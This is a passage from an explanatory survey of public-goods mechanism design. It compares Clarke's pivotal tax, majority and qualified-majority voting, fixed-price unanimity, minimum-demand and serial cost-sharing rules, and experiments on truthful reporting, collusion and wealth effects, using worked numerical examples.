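*Strength in Numbers* shows that the total a group can collect in this way grows only with the square root of the number of people. If each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, the paper's formula limits expected total payments to about 690 from 100 people and 6,900 from 10,000. If the project costs 100 per person, payments can cover the cost on average only if the smaller group builds no more than 7% of the time and the larger group no more than 0.7%. Yet the project would almost always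 be worth building, because the average value is 150 per person.

The large groups in which voluntary rules come close to efficiency avoid this problem because their costs grow more slowly than √n.

A planner who doesn't rely on known probabilities may face the same problem. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) studies a rule designed to be robust in a model where each person places either a high or a low value on the public good. In large groups, the rule almost never provides the good unless nearly everyone has the high value.

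### Majority voting as the fallback

These results assume that a refusal leaves the group without the project. They can change if a refusal leads instead to Grüner's majority vote with equal cost shares.

The next table shows what Ann, Bob and Carol can expect when each knows only their own value and all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-externality mechanism | 74.87 | −1.18 | −22.73 |
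| Majority vote | 71.11 | −4.44 | −17.78 |
| No project | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a refusal cancelled the project, both Bob and Carol would refuse. If it led to a vote, Bob would accept the efficient mechanism, because he expects to lose more under majority rule. Carol would still refuse, because the project goes ahead 68% of the time under the efficient mechanism but passes only 44% of the time when she votes no.

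With other probabilities, all three would accept. If everyone's net value is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, each person expects to do at least as well under the expected-externality mechanism as under majority voting, whatever their value. But if the highest value is 7 instead of 3, Hoffmann and Renes calculate that opponents of the project prefer the vote. In the 2012 version of the argument, Grüner and Yukio Koriyama find that efficient rules can also become acceptable in large groups, but only for certain distributions of values.

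Replacing a vote often gains little. Ann, Bob and Carol would each expect 54.17 from the efficient mechanism before learning their values, compared with 51.85 from majority voting. Mistakes can easily cancel an advantage this small. In Hoffmann and Renes's experiment with values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the efficient mechanism should have given each group 1.59 on average, but the way people reported their values reduced this to 1.18, less than the 1.34 that majority voting achieved.

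In *Freedom*, Grüner (2023), like Bierbrauer, argues that a right to refuse may protect people against self-interested rulers. In an example about compulsory vaccination, requiring the rules to treat equal people equally can be enough. In another example, about free speech, only a right to reject the rules prevents inefficient and very unequal outcomes.

### Keeping people unsure which rule will apply

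The expected-externality mechanism works because people judge their reports by the average result. In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (August 2026), Odahara proposed a way to balance the budget when people judge by the worst result instead.

The example is a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1. The highest bidder wins and pays 6, which the auctioneer isn't allowed to keep. Before the bidding, the auctioneer announces two payment rules:

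- Under rule A, the first bidder pays the usual amount, and the other two share all the revenue.
- Under rule B, the second and third bidders pay the usual amounts, and the first receives all the revenue.

After the bidding, an event that nobody can influence determines which rule applies. The bidders know that either rule is possible, but not how likely each is.

| | Usual payment | Rule A | Rule B | Worst case |
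|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bidder, bids 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second bidder, bids 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third bidder, bids 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

Both rules balance the budget exactly. Each bidder's worst-case payment equals their usual payment, whatever anyone bids. Bidders who consider only the worst case therefore have the same reasons to be honest as in the original auction.

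Odahara proves that a designer can do this with any strategy-proof rule that never runs a deficit, such as Clarke's tax. In the running example, Ann would pay 50 under rule A, and Bob and Carol would receive 25 each. Under rule B, nobody would pay or receive anything. No one pays more than under Clarke's tax, but the scheme isn't pay-only.

The weakness is that few people consider only the worst case. If Bob reports −40 instead of −10, Ann's tax rises to 80 and the payment he receives under rule A rises from 25 to 40. Under rule B, his worst case, he gets nothing whatever he reports, so he has no reason either to lie or to be honest. If he thinks there is any chance of rule A, he gains by lying.

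The scheme also depends on people not knowing the exact probabilities. If everyone knows them, it works only for a rule that already balances. Guaranteeing each rule a minimum probability still allows exact balance but makes the payments larger. In one version with three rules, each has at least a 27% chance of applying, and one charges the winner 14 for an object worth 9. A group that used the scheme repeatedly might learn the probabilities, so Odahara considers it better suited to occasional decisions.

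Odahara regards the Bailey-Cavallo rebates as the more robust choice for organisers who are allowed to keep some money. In the auction, they return 2.67 of the 6 without requiring anyone to think only of the worst case. But they return nothing for a public project with equal shares.

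## Balancing the budget by accepting some wrong decisions

A group can make honesty each person's best choice in every case and still balance its budget exactly, if it accepts some wrong decisions. The simplest way is to fix what each person will pay for the project before holding a vote. Nobody's vote can change their own price, so people do best to vote yes if the project is worth more to them than that price and no if it isn't.

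In a majority vote with compulsory shares, the losers have to pay too. Under unanimity, the group builds the project only if everyone accepts their price. Both rules satisfy universal participation, but only unanimity is individually rational.

| Rule | Decision | Ann | Bob | Carol | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke's tax | Build | 30 | −10 | −40 | −20 |
| Majority vote, shares of 100 | Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
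| Unanimity, prices of 100 | Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity, prices of 160, 85 and 55 | Build | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

With equal shares, both votes reject a project worth 30 more than it costs. Clarke's tax leads the group to accept it, but the group then pays 50 in tax and ends up 20 worse off than if it had wrongly rejected the project.

The last row captures the whole gain, but only because the prices happen to suit the three people's values. The designer has to choose the prices without using the reports, or Ann would understate her value to get a lower price.

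If all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely, the efficient decision would gain the group 162.50 on average. A majority vote gains 155.56, Clarke's tax gains 143.06 after subtracting the waste, and unanimity with equal prices gains 88.89. Unequal prices would make unanimity worse here. For example, the average gain is 81.94 with prices of 160, 85 and 55.

### Why a vote can beat the efficient decision

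The comparison is simplest for two people whose net values are each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The efficient decision would give them a combined gain of 1/3 on average, but Clarke's tax takes half of that, leaving 1/6. If they instead vote and build only when both are in favour, they build a quarter of the time and gain 1 on average when they do, for an overall average of 1/4. Voting therefore loses 1/12 through wrong decisions, half the 1/6 wasted under the tax.

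Drexl and Kleiner prove a more general result. They consider all strategy-proof rules that never run a deficit, satisfy universal participation and have an anonymous decision. Among these, the rule with the highest expected welfare after taxes is a qualified majority vote, in which the group builds if the number of yes votes reaches a fixed threshold. The theorem requires people's net values to be independent draws from the same distribution, with "increasing hazard rates".

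For a supporter with net value w, the hazard rate is f(w)/(1 − F(w)), where f is the probability density and F(w) is the chance of a value below w. It measures how likely a value is to be just above w, given that it is at least w. The theorem requires that this rate never fall as w rises, and that the same hold for opponents as their losses grow. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all meet this condition.

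The proof works as follows:

1. By the zero-rebate lemma, the group has to waste every tax it collects. A supporter whose report is decisive pays the lowest net value that would have been enough to get the project built.
2. Suppose the designer lowers this cutoff slightly, to w. A person whose net value is exactly w gains nothing, because the tax takes all of it. But everyone with a higher value now pays less.
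3. In the calculation of expected welfare after taxes, a supporter therefore counts for (1 − F(w))/f(w) instead of w. This is one divided by the hazard rate. An opponent counts for −F(w)/f(w).
4. If hazard rates increase, a strong supporter counts for less than a weak one. With values spread evenly between −1 and 1, for example, a supporter counts for 1 − w.
5. A strategy-proof rule can't respond to stronger support by cancelling the project. The best it can do is to count all supporters equally and all opponents equally, which is a vote.

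If supporters gain G on average and opponents lose L on average, the group should build when the number of yes votes is at least

n·L/(G + L).

The threshold is the number of yes votes at which the supporters' expected gains cover the opponents' expected losses. It is half the group if the average supporter gains as much as the average opponent loses, and two thirds if the average opponent loses twice as much.

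In the running example, with all values between 0 and 300 equally likely, supporters gain 100 on average and opponents lose 50, so the threshold is exactly one vote out of three. A project with just one supporter has an expected value of zero, so it makes no difference on average whether the group requires one vote or two. With a threshold of one, Ann's vote alone would get the project built.

Drexl and Kleiner's result also explains why groups might choose voting even after learning one another's values. For any set of values, at least half the members like the outcome of a simple majority vote at least as much as the outcome of any other rule in the class, because the winners of the vote get the decision they want without paying a tax. In the running example, Bob and Carol prefer the vote and only Ann prefers Clarke's tax.

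Shao and Zhou (2016), in *Voting and optimal provision of a public good*, independently reached a related result. They find that a quota rule has the highest average welfare among strategy-proof rules that never run a deficit and satisfy a further condition they call "kind". When members are known in advance to differ, they find that a committee rule, whose outcome can depend on who votes yes as well as how many do, is best in a large class and beats every pivotal mechanism. Neither paper's theorem implies the other's, because Clarke's tax is anonymous but not "kind", and a "kind" rule need not be anonymous.

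### Fixed prices when anyone may refuse

If people may refuse to take part, a majority vote is no longer possible, because the losers wouldn't pay. Kuzmics and Steg prove that, among all strategy-proof and individually rational rules that never run a deficit, the best is to set each person a fixed price, with the prices adding up to the cost, and build only if everyone accepts. This holds for any probability distribution of people's values, even if the values are correlated.

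The proof turns any rule of this kind into a fixed-price rule that does at least as well:

1. Let kᵢ be the lowest value that person i could report with the group still building. Someone with exactly this value must be willing to take part, so person i can't pay more than kᵢ. The payments have to cover the cost, so the kᵢ must add up to at least the cost whenever the group builds.
2. Higher reports by the others can only lower kᵢ. It is therefore lowest when everyone else reports the highest possible value. Call this minimum mᵢ.
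3. If the group ever builds, it also builds when everyone reports the highest possible value. By step 1, the mᵢ must add up to at least the cost.
4. Set each person a fixed price no higher than mᵢ, so that the prices add up to exactly the cost.
5. Whenever the old rule would have built, each person's value is at least kᵢ and so at least their new price. Everyone accepts, and the group still builds.
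6. The new rule may build in other cases too, but only if everyone accepts, so the project is then worth its cost. It also collects no surplus.

The efficient rule fails at step 3. If Bob and Carol both report 300, the group builds regardless of what Ann reports, so her mᵢ is zero. Bob's and Carol's amounts are zero for the same reason, so the three amounts can't add up to 300.

Some rules other than fixed prices also balance the budget exactly. Suppose everyone's value is known to be between 60 and 300, and the group builds if Ann's and Bob's values add up to at least 480. Ann pays 480 minus Bob's value, Bob pays 480 minus Ann's, and Carol receives what is left after the project is paid for. If Ann's value is 270 and Bob's is 240, they pay 240 and 210, and Carol receives 150. The rule is strategy-proof and everyone gains, but the decision doesn't depend on Carol's value, and the group rejects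 many projects it would build under fixed prices. Kuzmics and Steg show that an exactly balanced rule can differ from fixed prices only if, whenever the group builds, at least one person has no power to stop it.

The prices can be negative if some people need compensation. In the forest example, where the landowner would gain 100 and the neighbour would lose 30, the efficient rule required 70 of outside money. A fixed payment of 50 from the landowner to the neighbour requires none, and both accept it. But if the neighbour's loss were 60, she would refuse, and a worthwhile development would not go ahead.

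When one person sells to another, the best rule is a single fixed price. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a price of 1/2 leads to trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade. This captures 75% of the possible gain. If honesty only has to be each person's best choice on average, the best rule captures 84%.

Athanasiou and Valletta (2023), in *Binary public decisions with a status quo*, derive fixed prices without comparing averages. They call a rule undominated if no other strategy-proof rule without deficits leaves everyone at least as well off in every case and someone better off in some case. If people may refuse, the undominated rules are those that fix an amount for each person, positive or negative, and make the change only if everyone accepts. Apart from any cost shares, these amounts always add up to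 zero, so the budget balances exactly without the designer having to require it.

Plain unanimity, in which every amount is zero, is the only anonymous rule among these. Any other set of amounts favours somebody, though there may be a reason for that. Athanasiou and Valletta give the example of a partner who has lent money to a firm and asks for repayment before agreeing to dissolve it. They don't say how a group should choose the amounts.

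### The lowest demand decides the quantity

The minimum-demand rule is the counterpart of unanimity when a group chooses how much of a public good to buy. The group raises the quantity step by step, with everyone paying an equal share of the cost, and stops as soon as one person wants no more. According to Kuzmics and Steg, *Strategy‐proof and Symmetric Social Choice Functions for Public Good Economies* (Serizawa, 1999) shows that a rule must be a minimum-demand rule if it is strategy-proof, exactly balanced and individually rational and charges people with the same preferences equally. The theorem applies when people may have a wide range of preferences, so it doesn't conflict with the special cases in which an efficient rule can balance its budget.

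If each must pay 6 per metre, Dan wants a path of 6 metres and Eve wants one of 2. Under the minimum-demand rule, they get a 2-metre path and pay 12 each.

| | Length | Dan's gain | Eve's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient length, equal shares | 4 metres | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Clarke's rule | 4 metres | 14 | −2 | 12 |
| Minimum-demand rule | 2 metres | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The path is only half the efficient length, but the pair get the same total as under Clarke's rule. For any two people with preferences of this quadratic form, the total under either rule equals the product of their preferred lengths. The minimum-demand rule also leaves nobody worse off than they would be without the path.

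With more people, the person who wants the least can limit what many others get. When Ivy joins, the path is still 2 metres long and the three gain 18 in total. They would have gained the full 24 under the balanced quadratic rule, but only because the designer knew how quickly each person's value for an extra metre falls.

### When the group can keep non-payers out

If a group can keep non-payers from using a public good, for example with a fence or a password, one reluctant person no longer has to limit how much everyone else gets. *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods* (Moulin, 1994) uses exclusion to improve the minimum-demand rule. Everyone shares the cost up to the lowest demand. The person with that demand then stops paying and can't use any further units, while the others share the cost of those units.

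Suppose Dan and Eve's path costs only 4 per metre, so each pays 2. Eve then wants 6 metres, so the minimum-demand rule sets the length at 6. Under Moulin's rule, Dan can extend the path at his own expense. He adds 2 metres, which are worth 10 to him and cost 8, so he gains 2 and Eve is no worse off. But Eve could also have gained 2 by using the extension, without making anyone else worse off.

Moulin proves that everyone prefers this rule to the minimum-demand rule when each further unit costs at least as much as the last. Both rules are strategy-proof even when groups of people coordinate their reports.

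For a yes-or-no project, the group can look for the largest set of people who would each pay an equal share of the whole cost. If Bob valued the project at 160 instead of 90, he and Ann would pay 150 each and exclude Carol. They would gain a total of 40, whereas Carol would have blocked the project under unanimity with equal prices. With the original values, excluding people doesn't help, because only Ann would pay even 100.

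Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, compare rules by their largest possible welfare loss. They find that this equal-sharing rule is the best strategy-proof and individually rational rule without deficits only when there are two people. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) uses payment rules for a single project to build rules for groups that share goods repeatedly without using money.

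### When a tax is better than a vote

A vote ignores how much people care, which matters most when a few people have far more at stake than the rest. Suppose two people are each equally likely to favour or oppose the project, with the same range of possible stakes on either side. Let m be the average stake, and s the average of the smaller of their two stakes. The efficient decision is worth m − s/2 to them on average. They get m/2 from a vote that approves the project only when both are in favour, and m − s under Clarke's tax. The tax therefore does better than the vote when s is less than half of m.

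If stakes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then m is 1/2 and s is 1/3, and the vote does better. But suppose nine people in ten have a stake of 1 and the tenth has a stake of 21. Then m is 3 and s is 1.2, and Clarke's tax does better. It leaves the pair 1.8 on average, out of a possible 2.4, while the vote leaves them 1.5.

An exponential distribution of stakes gives an exact tie because its hazard rate is constant. If hazard rates fall as stakes rise, strong supporters count for more than weak ones in the proof of the voting theorem, and the best rule uses taxes. Drexl and Kleiner write that Clarke's tax is then optimal, which is true for two people with symmetric stakes. In larger groups, however, their welfare formula can also favour the side with more people, so the best rule may lie between a vote and Clarke's tax.

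In a large group whose net values average zero and are equally likely to be positive or negative, a majority vote keeps a fraction m/σ of the possible gain, where m is the mean absolute net value and σ is the standard deviation of net values. This fraction is 87% if values are uniformly distributed and 80% if they are normally distributed, compared with about half under Clarke's tax. The vote keeps only about 10% if just one person in a hundred has a real stake, all such stakes are the same size, and everyone else barely cares but votes anyway.

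Schmitz and Tröger (2006), in *Garbled Elections*, prove that this kind of group is the worst case for majority rule. People who are almost indifferent outvote those who care, and the best majority rule can be hardly better than a coin toss, even in a very large group. They also show that the best majority rule comes close to full efficiency as the group grows if the average net value is clearly above or below zero and there is a known limit on how large any stake can be. These conditions also make a large group's Clarke tax small, so the choice between the two rules matters less.

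A vote can also fail because the designer doesn't know whether the supporters or the opponents care more. Suppose a subway line would make half of a city's residents lose 10 each, while the other half would gain 30 each if the city grows and 2 each if it doesn't. The line is worth building only if the city grows, but the vote splits evenly in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the best voting rule almost always builds, for an average gain of about 3 per resident. Clarke's tax would gain the city close to 5 per resident, because the residents' reports reveal which case it is in and the tax per head is tiny. Drexl and Kleiner prove that, in large populations, Clarke's tax does better than every voting rule in situations like this. If the uncertainty affects only how many supporters there are, not how much each side cares, voting remains the best rule.

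If members of a minority tend to care more than members of the majority, majority voting may not be the best rule even among those without payments. Suppose that whenever three people split two against one, each person in the majority has a stake of 1 and the third person has a stake of 3. The majority's choice is then wrong in every split. A strategy-proof rule can't follow the minority, but the group can toss a coin unless all three agree, which gives the right answer in half of the splits. For groups that are equally likely to favour either option, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) find in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that majority rule is the best anonymous, strategy-proof rule without payments if values are independent or if a strong preference in one person makes similar preferences more likely in others.

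In *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves “Pivotal Mechanism” as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control*, Listokin argues for a tax in organisations whose members have very different interests. Many organisations give votes to only one class of members, who can then exploit the others. A tax that measures stakes would let an organisation give more people a say.

The laboratory experiment in *One Man, One Bid* also supports using payments. Groups lost significantly more through voting than through a bidding rule that redistributed the money. Most of the gain from bidding went to people with moderate preferences. Participants' bids differed somewhat from the theory's predictions, apparently because they overestimated their chance of being decisive, but this hardly reduced the benefit. The result doesn't contradict Drexl and Kleiner's theorem, which covers only rules that can't redistribute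 anything.

### A vote or a lottery

The voting theorem also does not cover rules that treat people differently or use chance. One such rule picks a member at random, leaves that member out of the decision and gives them the Clarke taxes the others pay. The table compares average gains when net values are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| People | Efficient decision | Majority vote | Lottery | Clarke's tax |
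|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.375 | 0.406 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.469 | 0.467 | 0.269 |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.695 | 0.372 |

The lottery did better than the vote in the simulations by Hashimoto and Shiozawa. These exact averages agree for most group sizes, but the vote is better for three people and very slightly better for five. The vote is also a little better for Ann's group if all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely, with an average gain of 155.56 compared with 153.70 for the lottery.

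The lottery has a clearer advantage in large groups where the majority is wrong. Suppose there are three copies each of Ann, Bob and Carol. The project is worth 90 to the nine people in total, but six vote against it. Under the lottery, the remaining eight always build, because the total stays above zero whoever is left out. With more copies, the loss from voting grows without limit, while the loss from the lottery stays at zero.

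A group might still prefer to vote, because the lottery can treat two people with the same preferences very differently. Drexl and Kleiner cite experiments in which people cared about fair outcomes as well as fair chances.

### Finding the best balanced rule by computer

For a yes-or-no project with a right to refuse, finding the best balanced rule means finding the best prices. Kuzmics and Steg's argument also works if each person has a finite list of possible values. With a fixed number of people, a computer can then quickly try every combination of the lowest values at which each person would accept.

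It is not known whether a computer can always find the best strategy-proof, individually rational and exactly balanced rule in polynomial time when a decision has many options, even with only two people. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Conitzer (2026) poses this question in *Open problem*, a note first prepared for a research programme in 2015. The rule must not use chance, and the designer has a list of every possible set of preferences, with probabilities.

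If the rule may use lotteries, a standard linear program finds the best rule, because the probability of each option and the payments can vary continuously and every requirement is a linear inequality or equation. Without lotteries, each probability must be 0 or 1, and this method no longer works. The problem is also easy if the budget doesn't have to balance and wasted money doesn't count as a loss, because a Groves mechanism then solves it. Conitzer notes that if the rule can't use payments, the problem is NP-hard even when only one person reports, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

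## Checking that truthful reporting survives real people, groups and limited wealth

Under Clarke's tax, nobody can do better than to report their true value. But people may not realise this, may coordinate their lies, or may owe more tax than they can pay.

### How often people tell the truth

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested Clarke's tax in simple laboratory experiments where groups of five or ten decided on yes-or-no projects. Participants knew what each project was worth to them but not to the others. Very few reported their values truthfully. The misreporting cost much more than the experimenters had expected, and they did not settle the cause.

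Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that people didn't understand how their reports affected their payoffs, so they varied how much participants learned about this. In the "wide" version, each person experienced many different values for the project, and their reports came closer to the truth. In the "deep" version, each person also had detailed payoff tables, and many more reports were exactly true.

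Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, handed out payoff tables without explaining the rule. They also report the rates from the two earlier experiments.

| Experiment | What participants received | Dominant-strategy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Rule | Under 10% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Rule | 16% |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Rule and payoff tables | 47% |
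| Homma and colleagues | Payoff tables | 78% |

The last experiment was also easier in other ways. Forty students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology played in pairs for 20 rounds, and each student could see both payoffs. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other. With the cost split equally, their net values were −1 and +3.

The 78% includes some lies. Reports had to be whole numbers, and a report of 8 always gave the first person the same payoff as an honest 9. The first person chose 8 in 56% of cases and 9 in only 18%. Reporting 8 instead of 9 raised their partner's tax from 1 to 2, which took the pair's entire gain of 2. Honest reports would have left them half of it. In another 18% of cases, the first person reported 10. This removed the partner's tax, and it would have lowered the first person's payoff only if the partner had also reported exactly 10.

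These lies rarely led to the wrong decision, and the pairs built the project at least 93% of the time. Another 40 students faced the same project under a simpler rule, in which each offered an amount and the project went ahead if the offers covered its cost. These students built it only 79% of the time, but they kept about 49 percentage points more of the possible gain because they rarely paid more than the cost. In the journal version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, the two rules no longer differ significantly in how often they lead to the right decision.

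This comparison favours voluntary offers, because two people who know each other's values can easily find a fair split. In an earlier experiment by Marks and Croson with larger groups, offers covered the cost of a worthwhile project only about half the time. Healy compared five rules for choosing a quantity in groups of five people who didn't know one another's preferences, and found that a Groves mechanism was the most efficient.

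There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In *An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (1983), Tideman reported on college fraternities that used the tax for real decisions. But no observer knows what a real decision is worth to each member, so a trial like this can't measure how often people are honest.

### Why the truth is hard to find

In the running example, Ann would get the same result from any report of 50 or more, Bob from any report of −40 or more, and Carol from any report of −70 or more. Someone who misreports within these limits gets the same payoff, so they learn nothing from it. Kawagoe (2022) explains in *行動メカニズム・デザインに関する概説*, a survey of behavioural mechanism design, that people can recognise that truth is the best strategy only by considering everything the others might report.

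Lies can lead to a bad decision even when the liars pay no tax. Suppose Ann reports +80, while Bob and Carol each report −200. The total is −320, so the group doesn't build. Removing either Bob's or Carol's report wouldn't change that decision, so neither is pivotal and neither pays a tax. Ann could get the project only by paying a tax of 400. Nobody can gain by changing their own report alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although the group misses out on a gain of 30.

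Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call a rule "secure" if telling the truth is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium leads to the intended outcome. They prove that a strategy-proof rule is secure exactly when it has the "rectangular property". Suppose that, for some list of true values and some list of reports, each person would do equally well by switching to the truth while the others' reports stayed the same. The property requires that in every such case the outcome is the same as if everyone were honest.

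Clarke's tax fails this test in the example. Neither Bob nor Carol would gain or lose by being the only one to switch to truthful reporting, but if both switched, the group would build. Saijo and colleagues show that no secure rule can always make the efficient decision on a yes-or-no project.

Choosing a quantity can be different. If Dan claims to want a path of 7 metres instead of 6, the efficient length rises by half a metre whatever Eve reports, and under a Groves mechanism he always loses 0.25. Any lie leaves him worse off, so honesty is his only best response and the only equilibrium is the honest one.

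*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) compared two strategy-proof mechanisms, the pivotal mechanism with many Nash equilibria and a secure mechanism with only one. People chose dominant strategies clearly more often under the secure mechanism. But only the pivotal mechanism decided on a yes-or-no project, so the number of equilibria may not explain the whole difference. In the experiment by Homma and colleagues, the payoff table contained 96 equilibria in which the project failed, and no pair ended up in any of them. Bad equilibria may therefore be less of a problem than how often people can lie without lowering their own payoff.

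Kawagoe describes another explanation, from Shengwu Li. A strategy is "obviously dominant" if, from the point where it and any alternative diverge, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. People can recognise such a strategy without working through every case. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone.

Clarke's tax isn't obviously strategy-proof. If Carol honestly reports −40, at worst the group builds and she loses 40. If she reports −71, at best the others didn't want the project either and she loses nothing. The lie looks better if she compares only these two results. Under unanimity with fixed prices, she can see at once that refusing guarantees her zero and that accepting can never give her more.

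However, majority voting isn't obviously strategy-proof either. Carol may lose 40 if she votes no and the others outvote her, but she loses nothing if she votes yes and the others both vote no. Yet Hoffmann and Renes found that people voted according to their values between 89% and 100% of the time, depending on their value and the version of the experiment. Familiarity with voting may affect how people vote as much as the logic of the rule does.

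Advice can help too. Kawagoe cites an experiment in which more people bid honestly in a second-price auction after the experimenters told them that doing so was a dominant strategy. But he concludes that attempts to design mechanisms for people who miss the dominant strategy have not yet succeeded.

### Which rules people choose

Hoffmann and Renes also told participants that honesty would serve them best if the others were honest, but about 30% of reports were still false. They tested the expected-externality mechanism, where honesty is best only on average.

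Some of the mistakes are hard to explain. A quarter of the participants reported at least once that they would gain from a project that would harm them, or the reverse. In the version with possible values of −3, −1, 1 and 7, people who would lose from the project claimed to benefit from it in 22 of 99 reports, while people who would benefit claimed to lose from it in only 1 of 89. Reports like these caused most of the mechanism's losses.

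The next table shows how three-person groups would do on average, given how people reported and voted. The last column gives the share who chose the expected-externality mechanism over majority voting before they knew their values.

| Possible values | Mechanism in theory | Mechanism in practice | Vote in practice | Chose the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 36% |
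| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.68 | 42% |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 70% |

Most people chose the vote in the first version, where it did better in practice, and the mechanism in the last, where the mechanism had its largest relative advantage. In every pair of rules that Hoffmann and Renes tested, except the middle version in the table, the majority chose the rule that paid more in practice. That rule was usually also better in theory.

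Even after learning their values, between 73% and 87% of participants, depending on the version, chose the mechanism over a coin toss on whether to approve the project. Most of those who would lose from the project also preferred the mechanism, because it gave them some influence over the decision. A group may therefore agree on an efficient rule more easily if nobody can be sure of blocking the project by rejecting the rule.

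### When people coordinate their reports

Bob and Carol are unlikely to both report −200 by accident, but they could agree to do so. Bob would avoid a loss of 10 and Carol a loss of 40, and neither would pay any tax. Ann would lose her after-tax gain of 30. If the rule doesn't allow values below zero, net reports of −100 would work just as well.

Neither gains by breaking the agreement, but each has to trust the other. If Bob reports −10, Carol blocks the project alone and pays a tax of 70, which is worse than losing 40. Lying is worth the risk to her only if the chance that Bob keeps his word is more than 3 in 7. If Carol backs out, Bob pays 40 to avoid a loss of 10, so lying is worth the risk to him only if the chance that she keeps her word is more than 3 in 4.

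Supporters can use the same trick to get a harmful project built. If three people's net values are +20, +20 and −60, the group shouldn't build. But if both supporters report +100, it builds and nobody pays tax.

Even people on opposite sides can collude if they can pay each other. If Bob reports +40 instead of −10, the group still builds and he still pays no tax. But Ann is no longer pivotal, so she saves 50 in tax and could give Bob half.

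No other choice of hᵢ can prevent all such deals. Under a Groves mechanism, Ann's final position is W − hᵢ, where W is the maximal total value. Suppose Bob changes his report from −10 to 0 while Carol reports −40. If Ann's net value is 80, W rises from 30 to 40. If her net value is 20, the group doesn't build with either report from Bob, and W stays at zero. Ann's hᵢ would have to rise by 10 in the first case and stay the same in the second to keep Bob's report from affecting her position. But hᵢ can't depend on her own report, so in at least one case Bob can help her by lying, without losing anything himself.

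Elaine Bennett and David Conn proved in 1977 that truthful reporting is no longer guaranteed if pairs of people can coordinate. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979), by Green and Laffont, gives a stronger result for yes-or-no projects. If people can have any preferences, no efficient rule can ensure that even a single coalition, whatever its size, reports truthfully.

Laffont and Maskin prove similar results for choosing a quantity, assuming that preferences are smooth and that each person's report always affects the quantity. Under these assumptions, no efficient, strategy-proof rule can resist collusion by even one pair of people. For any coalition size from two people to one fewer than the whole group, some coalition of that size can sometimes gain by colluding. The rule can resist collusion by the whole group only if its budget always balances, since otherwise the members could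 gain by coordinating their reports to reduce the money wasted.

Some protection against collusion is possible in special cases. Laffont and Maskin construct a rule for four people with quadratic preferences that gives each of them an incentive to report truthfully and also resists one particular coalition of three. The designer has to know in advance which three might collude.

Green and Laffont replied that collusion may matter less in practice. In a large population, a small coalition is very unlikely to gain much per member by lying, so it won't form if organising it is costly. A large coalition could gain more, but it has a free-rider problem, because every opponent of a project benefits if the coalition blocks it. Each would rather leave the organising and the risk of paying a tax to the others.

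This argument is not very reassuring for a small group whose members know one another. In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012) had laboratory groups choose among several options, some of which set two subgroups against each other. Everyone knew everyone's preferences, and one subgroup had a simple way to collude. Its members rarely did so until the experimenters let people in the same subgroup communicate. In an earlier version, Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber (2011) found that collusion grew over time with communication, but that experience didn't lead to collusion without it. Keeping reports secret wouldn't prevent collusion, because Bob and Carol only have to talk beforehand.

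### When willingness to pay depends on wealth

The proof that truthful reporting is best assumes that a tax of 50 always cancels a benefit of 50. This assumption can fail if people's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have.

Tideman and Tullock's voter would pay $22 to have option B instead of C, and $32 to have A instead of B, but only $50 to have A instead of C. The voter can't express all three amounts by putting one value on each option:

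- **Reporting 54 for A, 22 for B and 0 for C.** Suppose the others would choose C, and changing this to A costs $52. The voter gets A but pays $2 more than it is worth to them.
- **Reporting 50 for A, 22 for B and 0 for C.** Suppose the others would choose B, and changing this to A costs $30. The reported difference is only 28, so the voter doesn't get A, although they would have paid $32 for it.

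The first report is better in the second situation and the second report is better in the first. Neither is a dominant strategy.

With a yes-or-no project, the most a person would pay to stop it may differ from the least they would accept to put up with it. Say Carol would pay at most 40 to stop the project but would want at least 75 to accept it, because she cares less about extra money the more of it she has. If 75 is the right measure of her loss, the group shouldn't build, since Ann gains only 80 and Bob and Carol would need 85 in compensation. But if Carol reports −75 under Clarke's tax, she has to pay 70 to stop the project, more than she is willing to pay. She does better to report −40, and the group builds.

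The group could instead define her loss as 40. She would then be honest, but the group would build a project whose only supporter couldn't afford to compensate its opponents. The right measure depends on whether Carol is entitled to be free of the project or has to pay to avoid it. In an appendix, Green and Laffont prove more generally that if willingness to pay can depend on wealth, no tax rule can guarantee both honesty and the efficient decision.

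### When someone cannot pay the tax

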